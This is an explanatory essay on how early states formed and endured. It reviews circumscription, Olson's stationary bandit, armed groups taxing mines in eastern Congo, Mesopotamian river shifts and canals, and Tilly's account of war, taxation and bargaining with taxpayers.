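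The study examines how a state survived rather than how it began, but the Egyptian state did form during the driest spell of the past 8,000 years, as people moved into the Nile valley from the drying lands around it. Taxable grain still mattered there. Officials used gauges to measure the height of each flood, so they could estimate the harvest and decide how much tax to demand.

David Schönholzer and Pieter François tested circumscription worldwide by comparing the farming potential of each patch of land with the average of the patches around it, according to the blog post *The Origins of States*. The difference is small in the American Midwest and large in the Nile valley and the Basin of Mexico, and large differences strongly predict early states. Mayoral and Olsson report that Schönholzer also found this pattern when he compared only river valleys.

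The findings fit Carneiro's account of geography better than his account of conquest. Organised warfare usually came before the state, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, signs of conflict appear only afterwards. Circumscribed societies also cooperated more before they had states. About 76% had public goods such as irrigation, roads or food stores, compared with 20% of other societies. About a fifth of each group had hereditary status, which is hard to explain if being unable to leave was enough to create a ruling class.

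The blog post suggests that the link between cereals and states may be spurious, because circumscribed societies built more food stores and also formed more states. That is possible, but people build large food stores mainly when they have food that keeps. Mountains and deserts also did not move after 1500, so fixed geography cannot explain what Mayshar and colleagues found when crops crossed the Atlantic. However, the new crops may have changed how much better the good land was than the land around it. Grain and barriers therefore probably worked together, but the current evidence does not show how much each contributed.

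Scholars still disagree about the origin of the state, although Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, thought that nobody would still call the question unanswerable, as the anthropologist Paul Bohannan had in 1963. *Early State Formation* rejects circumscription completely and holds that early states formed only where wild food was exceptionally abundant. But abundant food in one place also makes the surrounding land poorer by comparison, so both theories would often predict states in the same places. A study of shifting rivers in Mesopotamia supports a different view, that people formed states to organise irrigation.

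### Why a bandit might settle down

Even when people cannot leave, a ruler may do better by not taking everything. In a 1993 article on dictatorship, Olson compared roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes all he can, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves behind. A stationary bandit controls one area and plans to stay, so he wants the villagers to plant again next year. They will plant little if they expect to lose the whole harvest, so he takes a regular share and keeps other bandits out.

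A simple model shows which tax rate brings the bandit the most revenue. Suppose villagers would produce 100 sacks without taxes, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of t, they produce 100(1 − t) sacks and the bandit collects 100t(1 − t). A rate of 100% brings in nothing, because nobody works. Revenue peaks at t = 1/2, when the villagers produce 50 sacks and he takes 25.

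Now suppose that he also earns a share s of what the villagers have left after tax, perhaps because he owns some of the farms. The income left after tax is 100(1 − t)², so he wants to maximise

100t(1 − t) + 100s(1 − t)².

His total is highest when t = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s)). If s = 1/4, the best tax rate for him falls from 1/2 to 1/3. He collects about 22 sacks in tax instead of 25, but the income left after tax rises from 25 sacks to 44, and his quarter of it rises from about 6 to 11. His total rises from about 31 sacks to 33, so self-interest alone is enough to make him lower the tax. If s = 1/2, the best rate is zero, and he lives entirely off his share.

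Actual harvest taxes could be much lower than this. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* puts the rate at 11% in ancient China and at a similar level in Egypt. This may be because farmers could also hide grain or leave, so a higher tax reduced taxable output much faster than the model assumes. If taxable output were 100(1 − t)⁸, for example, revenue would peak at t = 1/9, or about 11%. But the harvest tax was only part of the burden, since pharaohs also conscripted people to build monuments.

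### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studied modern bandits in eastern Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas. Ten surveyors visited 239 villages that served 411 mining sites. They trained local elders and people from the mining sector to reconstruct what armed groups had done each year, and checked the results against private interviews with households. The main analysis covers 1995 to 2013.

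Sánchez de la Sierra compared places with and without coltan or gold during sudden changes in each mineral's price. He used US prices because armed groups in Congo had little influence on them. In 2000, Sony announced that it would release the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and speculation pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier price by 2012. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, whereas a day's gold weighs at most about ten grams, and some miners swallow it to hide it from inspectors.

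In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold areas. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, taxed the loads leaving by road and protected the miners. A doubling of the coltan price raised an index of taxation, protection and armed control at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out.

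Gold drew armed groups to the villages where the miners' families lived and spent their money. A doubling of the gold price raised an index of armed control and protection there by 0.33 standard deviations. Groups sold work permits to miners, taxed food markets and set up tax offices. High coltan prices instead led groups to dismantle village administration, probably because a roadblock brought in more money for less effort.

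Some groups came to look much like states. In 2017, one of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took censuses, punished theft, ran monopolies on beer and cigarettes, and had its own anthem.

The gold results complicate the theory of appropriability. Armed groups could hardly tax the gold itself, but this did not keep them away, because they taxed people and markets instead. Such taxes require lists, clerks and the help of local chiefs, and the NDC-R's tax tokens resembled those of the Belgian colonial state. The first rulers had no earlier state to copy. The choice of crop may therefore have mattered most when states were new, before rulers had learned to run an administration.

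Some villages gained from having a bandit. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by counting the cattle that households acquired, the weddings held in the village and the people who moved in. Compared with villages that had no bandit, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under army units, which often ran their own illegal protection rackets. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign interests. Because bandits may choose richer villages, he also compared villages before and after a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups withdraw. This gave a larger estimate for militias, 0.71 standard deviations.

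Militias may have treated villagers better because they had a larger stake in local prosperity, as in the model. But most of the gain came from regional militias, whose local ties were fairly weak. On average, only 29% of their members shared the village chief's ethnicity, compared with 93% in village militias. The village militias brought no clear benefit, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. All these results depend on people's memories of events up to about twenty years earlier.

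Olson's argument holds only if the bandit expects to stay, and later research in the same region supports this. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, studies a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels then plundered those villages. An earlier version of the research, *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only when their control is secure for a long time. A government that stops a bandit from collecting taxes but cannot protect the villagers from him may leave them worse off.

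### Adding weapons to food and barriers

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of more than 300 states, the researcher Luke Kemp combines lootable food and blocked exit with weapons that a few people can monopolise. Stephen Riggins explains in his Peace Magazine review (2026) that wooden spears are easy to make but metal swords are much harder, so elites could keep the most frightening weapons for themselves.

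The other theories don't explain what stops people from killing a would-be ruler. Stored grain gives him something to take, and a desert keeps his neighbours from leaving, but they could still ambush him, just as a Hadza man could ambush a bully. An ambush becomes much more dangerous for the attackers if the ruler's followers have weapons that nobody else can get. The need for such weapons could also help explain the long delay in western Asia, where people stored grain for thousands of years before anyone had a metal sword.

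The first states in Mexico formed long before metalworking reached the region, so metal weapons cannot have been essential to state formation. Organisation may have given rulers a similar advantage there, since a hundred men with ordinary spears can dominate a much larger number who do not act together. Local bandits do not need scarce weapons either. Guns are common in eastern Congo, where 132 armed groups were active in 2017. Widely available weapons may help small groups of bandits settle in one place but make it harder for any of them to build a large state.

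Kemp's three-factor explanation is more complete than a theory based only on crops or barriers, but it is harder to test. Once historians know that a state arose somewhere, they can usually find food worth stealing, some barrier to leaving and a weapon that few people owned. A fair test would have to measure all three factors before checking where states arose, and include places where all three were present but no state appeared.

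Riggins thinks that Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about the culture that gave people's lives meaning. He also reports that critics have accused Kemp of overstating the harm governments do and the benefits of their collapse. Evidence from before the first states gives some support to the charge about governments. In every early region that Schönholzer and François studied, people had irrigation, food stores or other public goods before they had a state, and they may have given some authority to whoever organised the work.

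## How authority granted for shared problems can become permanent

People who share a canal have to agree on who digs it, who clears out the silt and how much water each family can take. They may willingly give authority to someone who can settle these questions. Hobbes thought such a bargain should create an absolute ruler, whereas Locke wanted a limited government to settle disputes and protect property. Rousseau suspected that the bargain would favour the rich, who had more property to protect.

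### Jobs that never end

The cooperative account explains more easily than theories of extraction how someone could gain power in a society where people mock, desert or kill anyone who tries to rule them. An ambitious man can rise without provoking them by taking on work that they want done. The anthropologist Elman Service, a leading advocate of this view, thought that early chiefs kept their position largely by providing benefits, such as redistributing goods and settling quarrels. Such a chief needs no armed followers at first, because his neighbours would lose by getting rid of him.

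How long a coordinator's authority lasts depends on the job. A communal hunt is soon over, but canals keep silting up, and a grain store needs a guard until the next harvest. A community that always needs a coordinator may end up with a permanent office that nobody meant to create.

Wittfogel thought that large canal networks required a state to run them, and that this state then became repressive. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, found that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic, on a 21-point scale, than countries that relied on rain. Because autocrats might have built more canals, they used geography to estimate how much irrigation could raise yields instead of counting actual canals. But they argue that landowners in dry regions monopolised the water and the fertile land, which is closer to extraction than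 to Wittfogel's state of canal managers. Wittfogel's theory also fits Egypt badly, although Egypt helped to inspire it. The historian J. G. Manning, in a passage that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, found no causal link there between control of irrigation and authoritarian rule.

### Trade between forest and grassland

Trade can also create a demand for government. The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1983 that people gain most from trade where two ecological zones meet, because each side has goods that the other lacks. Traders need peace and order, which a state can provide. In a sample of 34 African societies, he found that those along such borders were more likely to have kings.

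In *Ecology, trade and states in pre-colonial Africa*, Fenske (2011) tested this on 440 societies, using Murdock's count of levels of authority. He measured ecological diversity as 1 − Σs², where each s is the share of a society's territory covered by one type of vegetation. A society entirely in forest scores 0, and one with half forest and half grassland scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. The Yoruba of West Africa scored 0.58 and had three levels of authority, while the Yako, in the same broad region, scored 0 and had none. In *On Origins of African States*, a later summary of his work, Fenske estimated that moving a society from uniform to typically diverse land would raise its chance of having any central authority by 7 to 13 percentage points.

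The effect is modest, and it could partly reflect strong states conquering the best places for trade. Fenske had no data on these societies over time, so he could only check the histories of the cases that most influenced his results. He was also surprised to find that, other things being equal, African societies that grew roots and tubers had more central authority, the opposite of what the grain theory predicts. He suspected that some unmeasured feature of societies in the forest zone explained this.

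Fenske also tested several ways trade might have led to states, and the evidence best supported class divisions between rulers and ruled as the link. Trade may therefore have benefited most people while providing income for a ruling class. A stationary bandit would also want to settle near a busy market.

### A river changes course

Places where people gain a lot from cooperating often also have wealth worth seizing, so most evidence about where states arose fits both the theory that states formed to organize cooperation and the theory that they formed to extract wealth. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, found a case in which the two theories make different predictions.

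Southern Iraq has too little rain for farming. Around 3000 BCE people could farm only near the rivers, where each community could water its own fields. Sediment had raised the riverbeds above the plain, and only natural banks held the water in. Heavy rain in the mountains of Turkey and Syria could double the flow of the Tigris in two days. In about 2850 BCE the river broke through its banks. Downstream of the break it took a new course, typically 30 to 40 kilometres away, while upstream its course did not change.

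Farmers who lost their river could move, become herders or bring the water back through a long canal. Such a canal served several communities, which had to share the digging and trust each other not to take too much water, so these farmers had more to gain from a coordinator. They also had less for a bandit to take, because their dry fields produced nothing. New states should therefore have appeared where the river had been if people founded them to cooperate, but along existing rivers if elites founded them to extract wealth.

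Allen and colleagues divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and followed them through five archaeological periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water did not change. To identify states, they used maps of ancient borders and the remains of palaces, temples and ziggurats (large raised platforms at the centre of government districts). They treated clay tablets in a city as a sign that people paid tribute, because most surviving tablets from the period record it.

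| Outcome | Effect of losing the river | Average across all periods |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Square belongs to a new state | +11 points | 3% |
| Square belongs to an older state | +2 points | 3% |
| Square has a canal within 5 km | +12 points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 points | 14% |
| Nearest city has tablets | +21 points | 19% |
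| Administrative buildings in nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

Before the river shifted, five cities in the area had administrative buildings: Uruk, Eshnunna, Khafagi, Tell Uqair and Tell Jemdet Nasr. By about 2700 BCE, the last three were no longer seats of government, Uruk and Eshnunna had expanded, and new states had formed around Nippur, Adab, Umma, Larsa and Abu Salabikh. Before the shift, the grid squares that lost their river had followed trends similar to those in the other squares.

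The layout of the villages provides a more direct test of cooperation. One canal could serve several villages if they lay in a north–south line, but villages in an east–west line each needed their own. Losing the river raised the chance of belonging to a state by 22 percentage points where villages could share a canal, and made no difference where they could not. The effect was also 18 points in densely settled areas, compared with 3 in sparsely settled ones. This may explain why states were so rare, since people who lost their water usually found it easier to leave.

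The tablets also give some idea of who governed. The word *lugal*, literally "big man", appears on them only after the river moved. It referred to the head of the leading lineage, a large group of kin. Allen and colleagues think a lugal could not enforce orders on ordinary people. He worked through the heads of other lineages, who organised the labour and collected tribute from their own members.

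This is good evidence against the idea that rulers settled where there was most to steal, but weaker evidence that people consented. Tablets can record tribute without showing that people had a choice about paying it. A far-sighted strongman might even have preferred the dry land, because controlling the only canal would let him cut off farmers who refused to pay. Several of the measures for each square also come from the nearest city, so the data for hundreds of squares depend on a few excavations. The results do hold up under different ways of calculating statistical uncertainty.

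The new states were also not the first in the region. Uruk had public buildings by about 3900 BCE, so the founders of Umma or Nippur had something to copy, and a river shift a thousand years later cannot explain how Uruk began. In *Morphodynamic Foundations of Sumer*, Giosan and Goodman (2025) suggest that early cities relied on tides to push fresh river water into short side channels, which required little organisation. As growing river deltas closed off the head of the Persian Gulf, the tides weakened and the cities had to build large canals. This account also starts with people losing an easy source of water. But Giosan and Goodman think that concentrated labour and more intensive grain farming then made the harvest easier to appropriate, so the same canals could have served both cooperation and extraction. They note that texts and radiocarbon dates confirm large waterworks only from about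 2500 BCE, some two centuries after the new states appeared.

### Early states with little at the centre

If the first governments were mainly coordinators, some early states should have had little central authority. Heldring compared the eight places where scholars usually say pristine states arose. Seshat classes three as unitary states: Egypt, Susiana in Iran and the Zapotec state in Mexico. It classes Harappa, Erlitou in China, Cuicuilco in the Basin of Mexico and the early Andean states as quasi-polities. It gives no level for Uruk, which Heldring groups with the quasi-polities based on the river study.

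He also counted how many of these states had dedicated government buildings, full-time officials, professional priests, professional military officers and writing. None had all five. Most had priests and some writing, but most had no recorded officials or officers.

Heldring then picked 51 societies that are missing from the usual list even though they had no predecessors in the databank and were among the earliest in their language family. These societies varied just as widely. Angkor in Cambodia was a unitary state with all five features, while Aksum in Ethiopia had only nominal central authority. He concluded that the usual list reflects scholarly habit more than any consistent rule.

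The comparison suggests that a society could build cities and keep written records without putting anyone firmly in command. But a government can seem absent because the evidence for it is missing. Lava covers much of Cuicuilco, for example. Seshat records government buildings in only two of the seven pristine states with data, yet the specialist reviews that Heldring cites describe palaces or other public buildings in most of the seven. Uruk's classification as a quasi-polity also adds little independent support for the cooperative theory, because the classification comes from a study that argues for that theory. And Angkor arose thousands of years after Uruk, when there were already many states to copy.

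### From coordinator to ruler

A coordinator who at first needs people's consent can gradually stop needing it. Suppose each farmer grows 12 sacks of grain a year with canal water and could get the equivalent of 7 by herding. Running the canal costs 1 sack per farmer. As long as the farmers can easily appoint someone else, the coordinator cannot charge each of them much more than 1 sack.

After some years, only he and his clerks know which families have a claim to water, who has paid and how much grain is in the store. If each farmer would lose 2 sacks to missed water and spoiled grain by replacing him, he can charge up to 3. A generation later, the farmers have sold their herds and other people use the pasture, so leaving would bring each farmer only 4 sacks. If nobody else can run the canal by then, he can charge up to 8. At that charge, the farmers are worse off than their herding ancestors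 were, but none would gain by leaving.

People under a coordinator could gain by acting together against him, as foraging bands do against an upstart. Controlling the food store helps him prevent this, because he can feed his supporters and let rebels go hungry. Religion can make his office seem sacred even though it began as a practical arrangement. People who choose each new coordinator can bargain over his powers, but they lose that opportunity when the office passes automatically to his son.

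### Palaces in Mesopotamia

Historians can check parts of this sequence against Mesopotamian records. New palaces went up at Umma, Nippur and Adab in the period when the river moved. Giosan and Goodman write that over the following centuries dynasties replaced priest-kings and public assemblies, and that control over labour came to centre on large waterworks. Late in the third millennium BCE, scribes compiled the Sumerian King List, which gave local rulers a divine origin and opens with the words "After the kingship descended from heaven, the kingship was in Eridu". According to historians cited by Allen and colleagues, assemblies that decided by consensus disappeared around 2000 BCE and slavery took on a larger role. By the reign of Hammurabi, around 1750 BCE, the region was more firmly centralised.

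There is direct evidence of palaces, dynasties, religious sanction and growing coercion, but the connections between them are mostly inferred. Building and maintaining canals was an important royal duty, so some kings plausibly inherited an office that began with managing water. However, the evidence is not enough to trace any dynasty back to a water manager. It also does not show that a lugal used grain stores or knowledge of water rights to escape an assembly's control, or how far dependence on canals kept farmers from leaving.

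It is also unclear whether the assemblies lost their power early in the third millennium BCE or only towards its end. If they lost it late, canals are less likely to have been the main cause, because by then the cities had fought over water and land and the Akkadian empire had ruled them all.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The theories differ most clearly over what came first. In eastern Congo, armed men arrived, took control and then offered protection. In most of the places in southern Iraq that lost their river, people seem to have needed canals before they had a state. The theories should also differ over what happens when people no longer need a service, because a coordinator's authority should fade while a ruler who relies on force should keep his. That would be a good test, but it requires a case in which the need disappeared while the means of coercion remained.

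Some of the evidence fits both the theory that rulers acted as bandits and the theory that communities organised to solve shared problems. When people can easily move away, a bandit loses his victims, and a community has less reason to stay and organise a canal. Allen and colleagues studied six river shifts over the past 7,000 years, four of them under established states. Across all six, they found that canals became 11 percentage points more likely in places that lost their river. They read this as a sign that rulers gave something back to society, but a stationary bandit would also dig canals to restore the harvests he taxed.

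In a separate survey article, Heldring (2025) concluded that the dispute remains unresolved. It is hard to settle partly because both theories can be true of the same state at different times. Cooperation better explains how authority began among people who could still desert or kill a would-be ruler, while extraction better explains what some rulers did once their subjects could no longer replace them. Allen and colleagues accept that a government needs some power to enforce decisions, and that it can later use this power to repress people or take their wealth.

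Defence can meet a shared need and entrench a leader from the start. Only one city in the study had a defensive wall before the river moved, and nine did afterwards. A wall protects everyone inside it, but people who fear their neighbours may find it hard to dismiss the man who commands the defenders.

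## How war and taxation build states and force rulers to bargain

Defending a city takes a steady income to feed guards, replace weapons and repair damage after a siege. To collect that income, a ruler needs officials who know what people own. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that Europe's national states grew mainly out of this need for revenue. War also gave some subjects bargaining power, because a ruler who depends on people's money and military service has a reason to listen to them.

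### From war to tax offices

In Tilly's account, a lord goes to war to hold off his rivals. He can live on plunder for a while, but a long war requires taxes or loans, and lenders want to know that future taxes will repay them. Regular taxes require assessors, accounts, courts and police, which also help him control rivals at home. That control makes the next tax easier to collect and the next war easier to fight. Tilly thought few rulers foresaw the result.

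Rivals at home were a serious problem for kings because lords supplied the royal armies. The Tudors broke up the great lords' bands of armed followers and demolished their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel nobles in the 1620s, but the crown took another half-century to make its monopoly of force effective.

Tilly compared this to a protection racket. If defence costs a prince 50 and he collects 75 in taxes, he keeps 25 as tribute, much like Olson's stationary bandit. Rulers often provoked or invented the dangers they offered protection from. Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", so the argument depends on what historians have found elsewhere.

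### England's taxes

Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off royal property and to levy taxes only for war. Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) measures tax burdens in days of urban wages per person. England's burden rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in the late eighteenth century, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

Many economists date Britain's fiscal success from the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament. O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, puts the turning point in the Civil War of the 1640s, which began as a tax revolt. Both sides had to pay for armies, and Parliament accepted for the first time that the state could tax goods made in the country, such as beer, salt and soap.

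Private syndicates collected most of these duties at first, paying the crown a fixed sum and keeping the rest. Royal officials took over customs in 1671 and the excise, the tax on goods, in 1683. According to the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state*, excise officers entered the service by exam and made up a third of all government officials by 1725. By 1783, Britain had more tax collectors than Anglican clergymen.

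Rough estimates put English taxes at 2–3% of national income in peacetime before 1689 and 8–10% afterwards. The government borrowed most of the extra money it needed for its wars. Its debt rose from about £2 million under James II to £834 million in 1819, or two and a half times national income.

This debt helps explain why taxes did not fall back after each war, since the interest was still due. Economists call this a ratchet effect. During the Napoleonic Wars, by Tilly's figures, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income, almost three times the French level. Taxes did sometimes fall, as when Parliament abolished the wartime income tax in 1816, but Robert Peel revived that tax in peacetime in 1842.

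War also enlarged the economy the officials could tax. Goods traded overseas, including tea, sugar and tobacco, accounted for more than half of the growth in British customs and excise revenue between 1689 and the early nineteenth century. The navy protected much of this trade and seized some of it from rivals.

### When war weakens states

Looking only at countries that survived centuries of fighting exaggerates how much war built states. O'Brien points out that rivals conquered and absorbed hundreds of European territories, and any tax offices those territories had did not prevent it. War was also frequent before 1500. Gennaioli and Voth note that medieval Europe and pre-colonial Bali fought often without building strong states. They also cite China's Warring States period, but that example fits poorly because the period ended in 221 BCE with a single state under a centralised bureaucracy.

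Their explanation is that war builds states only when money wins wars. In their model, two rulers decide how much to invest in collecting taxes, knowing that war may come and that the winner will take the loser's revenue. If two states differ only in their revenues, R and R′, the first ruler's chance of winning is

R^λ / (R^λ + R′^λ),

where λ measures how much money matters. With twice his enemy's revenue, he wins two thirds of the time if λ = 1, but 97% of the time if λ = 5.

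For two identical states that face a probability θ of war, the model gives a simple result. Each ruler will raise

1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)

times the revenue he would raise in permanent peace. Suppose that war is as likely as not, so θ = 1/2. If λ = 1, each ruler raises 25% less than in peacetime, because an expensive tax system does little to prevent defeat and the enemy may end up owning it. If λ = 5, each raises 25% more. War strengthens both states only when λ is above 3.

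As money becomes more important in war, internally divided states fall further behind united ones. A ruler who must buy off or fight many local nobles before he can tax their districts has little chance of catching up, so he may stop trying. His more united neighbour invests heavily and then attacks him.

Gennaioli and Voth argue that gunpowder brought this change to Europe. Cannon could destroy medieval walls within hours, so engineers designed low, thick fortresses that were hugely expensive and slow to capture. Governments also began to keep trained armies and navies in peacetime. In data on 374 battles between 1500 and 1800, the richer side won less than half the time before 1650. After 1650 it consistently won more often than it lost, and its chance of victory rose with its advantage in revenue.

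The evidence for a change in 1650 is limited. The separate regression for the earlier period uses only 38 battles, compared with 215 for the later one. The estimated effect of money rises from 0.45 to 0.62, but the first estimate is very imprecise and the second is significant only at the 10% level. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, not proving cause and effect.

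The pattern in taxation fits the theory better. After 1650, the tax burden fell in a third of the 50-year periods for divided states, compared with an eighth for more united ones. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% of England's by 1780. Its assembly of nobles had to act unanimously, which blocked reform, and its neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves. Prussia, by contrast, took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the tax revenue there.

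### Iron, cavalry and large states

Three centuries of European history cannot show whether war had the same effect elsewhere. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns across the 373 societies in the Seshat data, drawn from 35 regions around the world. They measured social complexity by scale, hierarchy and government. Scale combined population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. Hierarchy was the average number of administrative, military and settlement levels. Government combined 11 signs of specialised administration.

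They then tested 17 possible causes. These included farm yields, the time since people adopted farming, irrigation, trade, money, public works, class divisions, grain, human sacrifice and belief in punishing gods. Two others concerned war. One was the variety and sophistication of weapons and defences, and the other was the arrival of iron and cavalry.

The model works in steps of a century. It asks whether a possible cause in one century improves the prediction for the next, once the society's existing level of complexity has been taken into account. Turchin and colleagues tried more than 100,000 combinations and penalised those that used more variables. The best equation for scale was

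Sₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2Sₜ − 0.04Sₜ² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C,

plus a random error. Here S is scale, A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and C is 0 before iron and cavalry and 2 once both have arrived.

One unit of scale means a tenfold increase in size. The arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 units in the first century, which roughly doubles a society's size. The negative squared term then slows growth until the society reaches a new stable level. With a yield of one tonne and 3,000 years of farming, that level is about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and 6.0 with both. A society in this example covers more than half the gap between those levels in three centuries, though these figures are only illustrative because the published coefficients are rounded.

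In Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major region. The delay after farming was much longer, most commonly two thousand years between adopting it and forming a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres. Of the regions that farmed by 500 BCE, 23% had no such state before 1500 CE.

Iron and cavalry were the strongest predictor of all three measures, though farm yields also had a significant effect on each. The models that combined farming with public works, trade or other shared needs fitted much worse, and neither irrigation nor grain had a consistent effect. This counts against cooperation as the main reason states kept growing. It is weaker evidence about how they began, because data in steps of a century can easily miss the few generations in which farmers in southern Iraq lost their river and founded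 new governments.

### How far the warfare result can be trusted

One concern is missing data. In 2021 several of the same researchers retracted a *Nature* paper about belief in moralising gods, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that its main result depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. In the 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues instead filled each gap repeatedly with different plausible values, so that the results reflected the uncertainty. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward* (2022), a reply to critics of the later work on religion, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues accepted that statistics alone cannot settle causal questions about history, though they thought the same of traditional historical methods.

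Weapons are also an indirect measure of war, since a rich society may own many kinds without fighting often. Turchin and colleagues reply that their measure correlates at above 0.9 with a separate measure of how intense warfare was. They also say they wanted to capture how much societies invested in defence when neighbours threatened them, which a count of violent deaths would not show.

That answer leaves out the civilian uses of iron and horses. Iron tools improved farming, and a ruler with horses can send orders and inspectors much further, in peace as well as war. These uses matter because the general measure of weapons had no significant effect on scale once the model included iron and cavalry. Turchin and colleagues found that huge empires followed iron after a much more variable delay than they followed cavalry, which suggests that better ploughs were not the main reason. But they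 also attribute the Aztec empire's small territory, less than 30,000 square kilometres, to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. Horses may therefore have enlarged empires partly by making transport easier.

Large states might also have developed better weapons, rather than better weapons producing large states. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, tested this using 46 types of military technology. A state's population, territory and quality of government did little to predict its later weapons. World population, iron, horse riding and closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia predicted them much better. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have been its original cause.

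This answers the objection about reverse causation well, but it does not rule out a common cause. The routes that carried horses and weapons also carried goods, religions and methods of administration, any of which could have helped states to grow. Individual cases make the military explanation more convincing. In Hawaii, several chiefdoms had fought for generations without uniting the islands. Soon after Western weapons arrived in the late eighteenth century, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to bring all the islands under his rule.

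Archaeologists remain divided over the warfare theory. Big Think quotes Turchin as saying that most of them oppose it because they dislike the idea that war could have any good effects. Robert Drennan, an archaeologist who was not involved in the study, found its case convincing but had a different reservation, that it gave a limited picture of how war and farming had changed societies.

In the same databank, Heldring also found that communities at every level of centralisation were at least as likely to become less centralised or disappear as to stay the same or become more centralised. Both results can be true, because war may enlarge the most successful states partly by destroying the others.

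These measures, like Seshat's scale of centralisation, do not show how many people held power. The king of a large state, for example, may still need an assembly's permission to raise a tax.

### Taxpayers who can refuse

Tilly thought popular resistance helped determine which kind of government a country got. Where people resisted taxes and conscription vigorously, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, and these limited what later rulers could do. Resistance worked best when part of the elite joined in. The English gentry's opposition to Charles I changed political institutions far more than any of the rebellions against the Tudors.

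Whether a ruler should bargain over taxes depends partly on the cost of collecting them by force. Suppose a king can force merchants to pay 20 bags of silver a year but spends 8 on collectors and soldiers, which leaves him 12. The merchants offer him 17 a year if he lets them approve new taxes. They would pay 3 bags less and he would keep 5 more, so he should agree unless he values setting taxes without their approval at more than 5 bags. Now suppose that trained officials with good records reduce the cost of forced collection to 2 bags. He would keep 18 by using force, so he should refuse the offer.

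In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, David Stasavage (2020) describes how rulers in many parts of the world tended to share power with councils and assemblies where they had few officials, knew little about what people produced, and had subjects who could move away. China's emperors had a capable bureaucracy early on, so they had less need for consent. European kings were weaker, and Stasavage traces their assemblies largely to this weakness.

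The order of events may therefore matter a great deal. England had a strong Parliament before it had an efficient excise service, so the new officials collected taxes that Parliament had approved. In Silesia, Prussia raised its revenue by bringing in salaried officials and suppressing the local assembly. War gave both governments a reason to improve tax collection, but only England's had to bargain for most of the money.

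The evidence on which kind of government raised more tax revenue is mixed. Dincecco's *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* found that states with centralised taxes and limits on the ruler had significantly higher revenues than fragmented, absolutist ones. Karaman and Pamuk's *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* found that, under pressure of war, representative governments were better at raising revenue in commercial, urban countries, while authoritarian ones were better at it in agrarian countries. A likely reason is that merchants' money is easier to hide or move than farmland.

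Bargaining over taxes spread power, but often not very far. The English Parliament represented property owners, who preferred taxes on goods such as beer to taxes on their own incomes and land, so ordinary people helped pay for wars without having a vote. Tilly observed that in Venice and Holland, where the state put most of its effort into protecting merchants, a small group of merchant families came to dominate politics.

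### Soldiers and votes

Rulers can also depend on people without property to serve as soldiers. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal as their military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in war, rises. A ruler who relies on a few expensively equipped warriors can let them exploit everyone else, but one who needs most of the country's men to fight has to keep their loyalty, and their training makes them better able to resist him.

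By this reasoning, one military change can both enlarge states and narrow the group that rules them. Few people could afford horses and armour, so an army of mounted nobles could defend a large kingdom while most of its people had nothing to bargain with. Ancient Athens, by contrast, depended on its navy, and the poor citizens who rowed its warships had full voting rights in the assembly.

Modern mass armies provide the most familiar examples. Gennaioli and Voth write that conscription on the scale seen after the French Revolution required political changes that Louis XIV and Frederick the Great would never have considered. Britain extended the vote in February 1918, near the end of a war in which it had conscripted millions of men, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. The law tied voting to military service by letting men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead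 of 21 and by barring most conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

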